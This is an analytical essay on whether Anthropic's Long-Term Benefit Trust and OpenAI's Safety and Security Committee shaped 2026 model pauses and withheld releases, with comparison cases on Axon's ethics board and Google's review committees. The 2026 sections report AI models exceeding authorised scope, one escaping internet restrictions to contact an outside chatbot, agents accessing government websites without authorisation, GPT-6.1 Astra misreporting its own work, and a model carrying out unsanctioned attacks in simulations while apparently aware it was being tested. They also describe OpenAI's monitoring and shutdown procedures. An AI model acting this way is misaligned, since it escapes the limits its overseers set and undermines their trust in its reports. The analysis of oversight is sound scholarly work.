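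The Trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. When Kreps was still the only director it had chosen, a critic complained in an online discussion that the Trust was entitled to fill three of the five seats and had filled just one. Kreps later left, and his seat was still empty in early October 2026, so the Trust's directors no longer had a majority. Trustees who expected a fight with management would have a strong reason to fill a vacancy quickly, so the delay suggests that they did not expect a fight. This is weak evidence, since finding a suitable director can take months.

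### Dropping the pledge to pause

From 2023, the RSP committed Anthropic to pausing the development and deployment of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and turned some demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones where the cost was comparable.

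Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee married to Daniela Amodei, led the work on the new version.

If the Trust were ever to object to management, it would most likely do so here, because the pledge was Anthropic's best-known safety promise and the policy required the company to consult trustees before changing it. The trustees very probably saw a draft, so the claim that they influenced version 3.0 passes a basic hoop test. Their opinion of the draft is unclear, since Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced the change and no trustee appears to have commented publicly.

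If the trustees had warmly supported an unpopular decision, Anthropic would have had a reason to mention it. Its silence is therefore slightly more likely if they were divided or opposed than if they were enthusiastic. But Anthropic might have regarded the consultation as confidential or routine, so the silence is only weak evidence, which process tracing calls a "straw in the wind".

There is also no published draft to compare with the final text. The strongest hint that the trustees demanded a change is the new approval right. Trustees who were worried about losing the pledge might well have asked for a veto over the argument most likely to replace it, that a dangerous model is acceptable because competitors have released similar ones. But Karnofsky's team also had a reason to offer the veto, since it made the new policy easier to defend. By contrast, only the attorneys general had any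 reason to want some of the conditions they set for OpenAI. If the veto is perhaps one and a half times as likely to appear when the trustees demanded a change as when they didn't, it should change a sceptic's view very little.

The trustees were also in a poor position to resist the policy. Bahl and Robinson had left a month before Anthropic published it, and Cuéllar had served for 34 days by then. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the directors the Trust had elected could not have outvoted the others. A right to be consulted would not have made up for that, because the board could hear an objection and adopt the policy anyway.

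The trustees may have agreed with the change. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, first reacted negatively but became more positive after studying the policy. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A trustee who had accepted that wider clause could reasonably have seen version 3.0 as a smaller step than the public did.

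A researcher can't easily infer from the lack of an objection that the Trust was weak, because the record would look the same whether the Trust had no influence or was persuaded. Telling these apart would require the trustees' written comments or a draft from before the consultation.

### Whether version 3.2 came from the Trust

Anthropic revised the policy again in the spring, reaching version 3.2 in April 2026. The known accounts do not show who asked for that version, but there is slight evidence about outside review.

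In an analysis last updated on 17 March, Williams and Freund wrote that outside review of a Risk Report was mandatory only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. They did not mention the Trust having a right to request a review. The blog post that lists such a right discusses a share filing of 1 June. If both accounts are accurate and complete, the right was added between mid-March and the summer, which would be consistent with version 3.2 having introduced it.

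Even then, the trustees might not have asked for this right. They would have had an obvious reason to want it, especially after losing members with technical expertise. But outside critics, including Williams and Freund, also wanted broader review, and those two complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Management could have added the right in response. Narasimhan's election in the same month may also have had an influence, though a new director would have had little time to rewrite a policy. There is too little evidence to credit the Trust with version 3.2.

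### What insiders say the trustees receive

An Anthropic employee who defended the company's governance in an online discussion wrote that trustees are consulted on changes to the RSP and receive the capability and safeguards reports before a model's release. He described the Trust as a backstop to keep the company on its mission, not a group that runs it day to day, and had seen no problems with that arrangement. Anthropic says it also shares its Risk Reports with the board and the Trust.

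These statements are believable within their limited scope because they name particular documents and several current and former trustees could contradict them. The employee has an interest in defending his employer, but he described a procedure and didn't claim it had produced a dramatic result.

The procedure matters because trustees who never saw the reports could not object to a release. But receiving a report does not show that the trustees influenced the release. Under version 3.0, Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance" staff, which does not mean that each of them can stop a model's release. Better evidence of influence would be a dated reply from the trustees, followed by a change in the release.

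### Whether stockholders can override the Trust

Critics say that trustees who did object could lose their powers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust was set up with what Anthropic called a failsafe, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains board seats. One commentator thought this a reasonable compromise for an untested structure but complained that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority. The Trust agreement also lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce its terms, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

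Critics at first mainly feared that investors would remove the Trust if it got in the way of profits. The share structure in the 2026 filing makes that less likely. Mowshowitz notes that Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. The founders' single Class F share gives them more votes than all public investors combined on ordinary matters. According to Financial Express, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone.

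The same structure makes it more worrying that, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Many of them may care a great deal about safety, and requiring their support is a real obstacle. However, two of the seven founders run the company, so the arrangement protects the Trust from outsiders but is weakest against the people the Trust was meant to restrain.

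Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, has said that directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders, and that what happened at OpenAI in November 2023 could not happen at Anthropic. His remark reassured customers but alarmed critics, who took it to mean that the board could not dismiss a chief executive for safety reasons if doing so would be very costly. That interpretation is probably too strong, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit reports that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

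Anthropic's main answer to its critics is that the Trust's job is to choose good directors. When Narasimhan joined the board, Shah described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission. By that standard, the Trust has done its job, though slowly, and nobody should expect it to contest decisions about individual models. But the evidence of restraint then has to come from the directors, whose deliberations are private.

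Nobody has publicly described a use of the override. It could still affect the trustees' behaviour, since people who know they can be overruled may save their objections for a crisis. The governance body would then be adjusting to management, which is the reverse of the usual anticipated reaction.

### Which acts count as interventions

The director elections come closest to an intervention because they are binding, dated and the Trust's own acts. They don't yet qualify as one because nobody has shown that management wanted different directors or that the new directors changed a later decision. A letter in which Dario Amodei opposed one of the candidates would be enough to show that the candidate's election was an intervention in the board's composition.

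Choosing trustees changes only the Trust itself. Being consulted on the RSP and receiving reports give the Trust access. Its right to approve some Risk Reports could lead to an intervention, but only if the trustees refused a report or made Anthropic change its plans to get it approved, and no such case is public.

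## Who decided the pauses and withheld releases of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each withheld models, limited access to them or stopped training them. If either company's governance body changed a decision about a model that year, the result was probably one of these actions, because they were costly and often interrupted management's plans. But management can also change its plans itself, with or without pressure from officials in Washington. The order of events and who explained each decision help distinguish between these possibilities.

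### The White House and GPT-5.6

In June, the two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. They cited security concerns and were still building a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes this account to one unnamed source and says the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

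Altman told employees about the limited release of GPT-5.6 in a memo, which The Information reported. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

The memo is the best evidence of who caused the change. If OpenAI's own safety staff or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had wanted a staggered release, Altman would have had little reason to attribute it to the government and complain about it to his employees. Axios also reports that Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. This makes it less likely that Altman was using a government request as cover for a delay he needed anyway, for instance because OpenAI was short of computing capacity.

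How much OpenAI gave up is less certain. The company had already been working with the administration on the release and had let officials preview the model's abilities, so management may have expected some restriction before the request arrived. Altman's stated preference suggests that he would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 more widely, but not that he had set a firm date. Axios does not mention OpenAI's board or the SSC.

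### Anthropic's suspended models

By then Anthropic had revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over what Axios calls a "rare Commerce Department directive". Management's prior plan is unusually clear in this case, because revoking access implies that the company had intended people to use the models. The reported cause is also clear, although it comes from a single clause in an article about OpenAI.

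The Commerce Department is not one of Anthropic's governance bodies, so even if the full directive became public, it would be evidence of government control rather than of the Trust's influence. The trustees may have agreed with the suspension, but Anthropic would not have needed them to persuade it to comply with a directive.

Other restrictions at Anthropic came from the company itself. In June it released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said at launch that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. She was describing the company's caution, not an instruction from its board or the Trust.

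Anthropic also restricted the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and halted some of its evaluations and training environments. The Trust receives safety reports before a release, so the trustees had a chance to comment on Mythos Preview. Nobody has publicly connected either decision with an objection from the trustees or the directors they elected.

### Astra and the August pauses

OpenAI did not announce its August decisions in the order it made them. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It did this before fifteen states wrote to the company in early August, so their letter cannot have caused the stop. OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks but did not announce this until 18 August.

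Meanwhile, staff were testing an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Astra having "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

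OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so it is hard to say how much the decision delayed the launch. The company later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both the model's development and its release.

The slowdown had begun before the test results. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The Hugging Face attack is enough to explain that slowdown. The Astra results then gave OpenAI another reason to be careful, and its own framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level.

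OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before it created the SSC. The committee might still deserve some credit for the framework, since OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would approve it. To credit the SSC with the August slowdown on this ground, a researcher would have to show that its members added or strengthened the rule that OpenAI applied to Astra.

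The government probably did not ask for this delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official may have wanted the administration to look less heavy-handed than it had in June. Officials had also briefed some companies that week on a new process for evaluating models, so OpenAI may have been trying to avoid another request. Still, nobody has reported a government request about Astra like the one about GPT-5.6.

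#### The two-week pause and the restart

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters before the company announced the two-week pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Pachocki called for work on ways to coordinate "this sort of pacing" between companies and between governments. Fortune notes that safety experts had used similar language in a public letter after the attack. Outside opinion therefore seems to have influenced how OpenAI presented the pause, but this doesn't establish that it influenced the decision to pause.

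OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not say who had confirmed that the requirements were met. If the SSC had ordered the hold, it would presumably have had to approve the restart, and *Path to Astra* would have been a natural place to mention that approval.

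*Path to Astra* is quite detailed on other matters, reporting for instance that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it describes delays to the model's development and release without naming the SSC, the board or any other governance body. The posts of 7 and 18 August do not name one either. These omissions are only slight evidence against the committee having forced the delays, because OpenAI rarely says what the committee did about a particular model.

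Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that two employees, research vice-president Amelia Glaese and researcher Fouad Matin, briefed reporters when OpenAI announced that it would limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Matin said that without appropriate safeguards, the same capabilities that help defenders could make attackers more effective. Dalton and Pachocki are also employees, but this doesn't show that employees made all these decisions, because OpenAI would probably have sent researchers to explain a technical restriction even if directors had insisted on it.

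The monitoring procedure OpenAI introduced that summer is better evidence for decisions by staff. When the system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A committee of part-time directors could not make such decisions in time. It could set the rules for them, but OpenAI has not said that the SSC wrote or changed those rules.

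At another point in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed to work for long periods. It did so because of incidents in which the model took steps that each looked acceptable but could together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. The company again identified the decision-maker only as "we".

### The September pause

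In September, a research model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI admitted there had been "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

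The company then paused training of its most advanced models, along with some testing and other work in which those models used tools. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Beaumont links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern agents going beyond what OpenAI had allowed.

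OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its second pause in three months, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI had also built Control Room, a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to proceed. A research manager or a committee could give that approval, so we can't tell from the requirement who makes the final decision.

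The SSC had just gained a more outspoken member when this pause began. Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining, and wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance" on overseeing risk. Given the dates, he could have pressed for the pause. But OpenAI had already paused training in the summer without him, and the September incident gave management a strong reason to pause again. The shutdown also suggests that employees were in charge at the start, because the confusion was among the people deciding whether to stop a run already under way.

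### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. In its other 2026 decisions, OpenAI mostly slowed work or restricted access, but here it abandoned a finished model shortly before its planned release. This decision is therefore the best candidate for a veto by the SSC, so the six checks for a single case are worth applying in full.

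#### Prior plan, act and timing

The prior plan is fairly well documented. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had intended to release the model within days or weeks, aiming for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it. It is unclear whether management still planned an October release in the last week of September or had privately dropped that date earlier.

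No public account describes any act by a governance body, such as a vote, order, refusal or condition from the SSC or the wider board.

Outsiders cannot check the timing either, because the dates when the committee met, staff finished the tests and management made its decision are all private. The result of this hoop test for the claim of a veto is therefore unknown.

#### The stated reason

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up but more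 likely to exceed its limits.

According to Reporter.gr's account of Jain's interview with the *Journal*, the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra because it was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Jain is part of OpenAI's management. In August, OpenAI told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*), so Jain was well placed to know the test results. Jain was not under oath, and the explanation made OpenAI look responsible. But Jain also admitted that a newer product was less honest than the one customers already had, and OpenAI would have had little reason to invent that.

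Even an accurate account of the tests would not show who made the decision. If the SSC had blocked the release, its members would probably have relied on the same results, and Jain could have given the same explanation.

#### Management's own standards

Even without instructions from the directors, management had good reasons to drop the model. On 1 September, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people wanted. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor worse at respecting limits would have contradicted this message within weeks, and OpenAI would have had to explain why in its system card.

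OpenAI could also hold a model back internally. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. These evaluations govern internal use, so they may not have affected whether GPT-6.1 Astra could go on sale, but they show that OpenAI's staff were already stopping models on the basis of alignment tests.

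In November, OpenAI again attributed the decision to its own safety standards, consistent with what Jain had said in September. The company was the source both times, so the second statement adds little evidence.

#### The Safety and Security Committee

The best argument that the SSC made these decisions is that it had the power to make them. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. However, OpenAI's own description of its release process does not require the committee's consent. The report may be a loose description of the committee's power to halt a release.

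In the same report, TechCrunch said that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI had not responded when asked for his views on its approach to safety. His silence is not evidence for or against a veto, because the report appeared more than two weeks before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and he had previously kept the committee's work confidential.

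OpenAI's November post is the only later disclosure known to mention both the SSC and the withheld model. It describes the committee's oversight only in general terms, without any mention of the committee considering GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may well have received a briefing and agreed with management, which would not be an intervention.

#### Government pressure

The government could conceivably have asked OpenAI privately to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request three months before it announced the GPT-6.1 decision, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. But pressure from Trump to withhold a model would have contradicted his public position. CBS News reported that he had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called worries about AI endangering humanity a "hoax".

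Officials and people close to them had also talked to reporters about the two earlier decisions. In June a source described the government's request, and in August a White House official said OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Nobody described a request in September, which is modest evidence that there wasn't one, though officials elsewhere in the government may have been more discreet.

State officials were also pressing OpenAI. California had already announced its investigation in September, which could have made management more cautious. It served its subpoena a day or two after OpenAI announced the decision, too late to influence it. No one has reported that any state asked OpenAI to withhold this model.

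#### Reputation and commercial convenience

The timing makes a reputational motive plausible. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected at the White House, and Altman was due to speak at the company's annual developer conference in San Francisco. Altman had recently joined other executives in calling for slower AI development, and withholding a model made his position more convincing.

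On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute added to the pressure by reporting that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation. Releasing a successor more likely to exceed its authority would have been awkward after the report. If OpenAI knew the findings in advance, they may have affected the decision as well as the publicity.

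However, the announcement also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson points out that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, that investors were reacting badly to talk of AI dangers, and that scrapping a model just before the developer conference would hurt. A company that wanted only good publicity could have delayed the launch without announcing that its model was deceptive. The conference may explain the announcement's timing better than the decision itself, because developers would have expected news about upcoming models. The *Journal* also reported the story first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date alone.

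OpenAI's management may have found it easier to hold GPT-6.1 Astra to a strict standard if better versions were close, a commercial explanation that deserves more attention than it has received. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jackson reports that the company also planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so by dropping Astra it lost a product launch but kept most of the work behind it.

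#### Independence of the sources and the result

On the reasons for the decision, the many news reports count as a single source, OpenAI. Reporter.gr relays the *Journal*, Israel National News relays CNBC, and the Associated Press and CBS News both quote Jain. Beaumont writes that researchers had voiced the security concerns, which suggests that the objections began with staff, but he may only be paraphrasing Jain.

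Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". He was contrasting a company's choice with a government's, so the phrase is not evidence about whether OpenAI's directors took part.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet their own standards. Reputation and commercial convenience probably contributed, since each made it easier for managers to act on poor test results. Government pressure is possible but has little support. A veto by the SSC is also possible, but the only evidence for it is that the committee had that power. A record showing that Altman had approved an October launch before the committee refused it would reverse this judgement.

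### The decisions compared

In the table, "strong" means that specific evidence favours an explanation, "moderate" means that the circumstances make it plausible, and "weak" means that it is possible but little else supports it.

| Decision in 2026 | Person or body credited | Public trace of a governance body | Support for the rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 (June) | Two White House offices | None | Government: strong. Management's own choice: weak |
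| Anthropic revokes access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (by late June) | Commerce Department | None | Government: strong, but from one report. Management's own choice: weak |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview and halts some evaluations and training environments | Anthropic | None | Management: moderate. Government: weak |
| OpenAI slows Astra (7 August) | OpenAI, under its own framework | None | Management: strong. Government: weak |
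| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | OpenAI, with Pachocki explaining | None | Management: strong. Outside pressure: weak |
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber functions (1 September) | OpenAI, with Glaese and Matin explaining | None | Management: strong. Government: weak |
| OpenAI pauses training again (late September) | OpenAI | Christiano had recently joined the SSC | Management: strong. Outside pressure: moderate |
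| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | OpenAI, with Jain explaining | A general reference to the SSC in November | Management: strong. Reputation and commercial convenience: moderate. Government: weak |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model (date unclear) | OpenAI | None | Management: strong. Outside pressure: weak |

### Why a real pause is weak evidence of a governance body at work

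OpenAI stopped training models and lost research time by doing so. The pause is good evidence of an active safety committee only if the company would have been much less likely to pause without one.

After an accident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, nearly any management would stop some work to find out what had happened, prevent a repetition and reassure customers. If the probability of a pause is 0.95 with a committee that actively restrains management and 0.85 with one that only receives briefings, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the committee was active should raise that to only about 32% after learning of a pause.

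A pause without an accident would be far more informative. Suppose a company stops a profitable launch even though the model has passed its tests and no official has complained. If the probability of such a pause is 0.10 with an active committee and 0.02 without one, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the same 30% rises to about 68%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values. None of the OpenAI decisions in the table is a pause of this kind, because each followed an incident, a worrying test result or a government request.

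The public also sees a biased selection of decisions. Management has good reason to announce a pause that it chose and can present as responsible, but much less reason to announce that directors overruled it. The best-publicised pauses may therefore be the ones in which a governance body had the least influence. A committee that made a company add a week of testing to an unannounced model might have had more influence without leaving any public trace.

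These pauses do not show that the SSC was idle. Its members may have asked hard questions throughout the summer and found that management had already done what they wanted. Disagreement is more likely to be found around the restarts of 28 August and 1 October, because by then the immediate shock had passed and the company was still losing research time. Minutes from either week showing that the committee refused to let training resume until staff met a further condition would be much stronger evidence that it intervened than the pause itself.

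## Reported and published committee decisions at Google, Microsoft and Axon

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust has published a vote or a written recommendation about a particular model. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and does not develop frontier AI, once had an outside ethics board that published votes and written recommendations about Axon's products. Press investigations describe projects that internal committees at Google and Microsoft refused or narrowed.

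Axon's board could only advise, and the Google and Microsoft committees consisted of staff, so none of these was a governance body in the strict sense. But outsiders know more about their decisions, which makes it easier to see what good evidence of a committee's effect looks like and what its limits are.

### Axon's promise on face recognition

When Axon set up its board in April 2018, 42 civil rights, technology and privacy groups urged the company to rule out face recognition. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, said the company was not developing the technology but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. In a May interview, published as Michigan Public's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), he called it "counterproductive" to say that a technology is unethical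 and that nobody should ever develop it.

The Axon AI Ethics Board gave its advice in June 2019, in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board*. The board's eleven members asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, which identify people by comparing their faces with a database. They thought the technology was too unreliable for body cameras, and were troubled that it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. According to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, Smith replied that, "consistent with the board's recommendation", Axon would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

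The timing and the stated reason both support the claim that the board changed Axon's position. In just over a year, Smith went from defending the technology to renouncing it for the time being, and he credited the board. The evidence of a prior plan, the first item on the checklist for a single case, is much weaker. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. Smith also cited "technological limitations", and the board noted that a camera's battery could not support scanning faces throughout a shift. Even without the board, Axon might well not have sold such a camera in 2019. The board's most likely achievement was to get a public promise from a company that had not ruled out the technology.

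Smith's promise was also narrower than the board's advice. The board wanted Axon to stop development, while Smith promised only not to commercialise the product on body cameras. *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019), a press release from the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, does not make this distinction clear. It announced that Axon had agreed to keep face recognition off its products. Smith (2025) later acknowledged in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had continued to research the technology in the laboratory.

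In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers had cameras that could detect roughly 7,000 people on watch lists, but the officers would not learn of matches during the trial, according to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial field research, not a launch. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

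Smith's account of the 2019 decision had changed by 2025, when he wrote in a post, "We said no," and did not mention the ethics board. A reader with only that post would conclude that management had halted the project on its own. His 2019 statement is better evidence because he made it when he announced the decision, although he had a reason then to flatter a board he had created.

A less famous case may be a better example of the board's influence. *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) says that Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media websites. The withdrawal suggests that Axon had built the tool, or at least had a more definite plan for it than it ever had for face matching. However, the claim comes from the members themselves, who gave no details of the tool or of what they had said about it.

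The board members' non-disclosure agreements may explain why. Members could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but had to keep it confidential if Axon never brought it to production. So if the board persuaded Axon to abandon a product early, which its members considered the best time to intervene, the public would probably never hear about it.

### Advice and resignation in the drone dispute

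In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a proposal for a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot, according to Policing Project (2023). After considering the proposal for more than a year, the board voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. Members also listed the controls they would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

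On 2 June, about a week after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger proposal to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to AI-powered surveillance. The board had never evaluated this use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which Axon's operating principles required. The board then rebuked the company, but Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

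Within days, nine of the 12 members had resigned and Smith had paused the project.

Smith announced the school drones even though board members had pleaded with the company not to. Strictly speaking, this did not defy the May vote, because the vote concerned a different use.

The resignations are a more plausible cause because they were new and happened at almost the same time as the halt. However, accounts differ on which came first. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, reports that Axon announced the halt on Monday 6 June, after most of the board had resigned. ADN America (2022) gives the same order but dates the announcement to Sunday. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, reports the reverse order, in which Axon pulled its plans but this did not stop the members from leaving.

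If Smith paused the project before he knew anyone was resigning, the resignations did not cause the pause. He might still have paused it because he expected members to leave and hoped to keep them, which would be an anticipated reaction. Because the members may have told Smith they were resigning before they said so publicly, it would take a dated record, such as an email giving notice, to establish whether he knew before the pause.

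Public anger is a serious rival explanation for the pause. Gizmodo attributes it to a backlash from the public, civil liberties groups and privacy advocates as well as the board. These causes probably worked together. Nine experts leaving in protest strengthened the critics' case, and their departure would have harmed Axon less if few others had objected. The board's failed advice also contributed, because members could point to a recent vote and a broken promise to consult them.

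Axon's original plan is better documented in the drone case than in the face-recognition case. In the press release that ADN America quotes, the company said it had "formally begun development" of the drone system. After the pause, Smith called the drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine, and said the delivery date he had given was not a real launch timeline. The first statement is better evidence of what he intended, because he had good reason to play down the plan by the time he made the second. Still, Axon gave up little by pausing a product that was years away.

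Axon had paused the project, but by January 2023 it was promoting weaponised drones again at its TASERCON conference, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of the former members' report on the project. The former members used the full report to set out the safeguards they had discussed, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police get legislative approval. But they no longer had inside access to Axon's plans or any standing to insist on being consulted. The Markup later reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

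Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in 2022. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products a year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Smith wrote that the Edmonton trial was proceeding with "insights" from the council, but did not say what the council had advised. In October 2026, Axon (2026) again cited the council when it announced a body camera with much more processing power for AI. The announcement does not mention face recognition or any change the council had requested.

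### What Google's and Microsoft's committees refused

The fullest account of internal committees at large AI companies is a September 2021 Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal (2021) republished. It is based on interviews with the companies' AI ethics chiefs.

A Google Cloud committee known as Lemonaid considered a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend money to. Its roughly 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in October 2020, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. They also told the business to avoid all deals involving creditworthiness until it had solved that problem. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a managing director who sat on the committee, confirmed the decision.

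Google hoped to enter a credit-scoring market that it thought could be worth billions of dollars a year, so refusing the deal meant giving up possible revenue. But the sales team may not have been pushing hard for it. Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and Pizzo Frey's counterpart in sales wanted a general ruling as much as she did. By October, some managers apparently wanted a clear answer more than the contract.

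Another Google panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services for reading people's emotions. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, then blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add to a tool for classifying faces in photographs, including embarrassment and contentment. Pizzo Frey and Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, described these decisions. The list of planned emotions makes this the clearer case of a changed product, although Google is the only source for the list.

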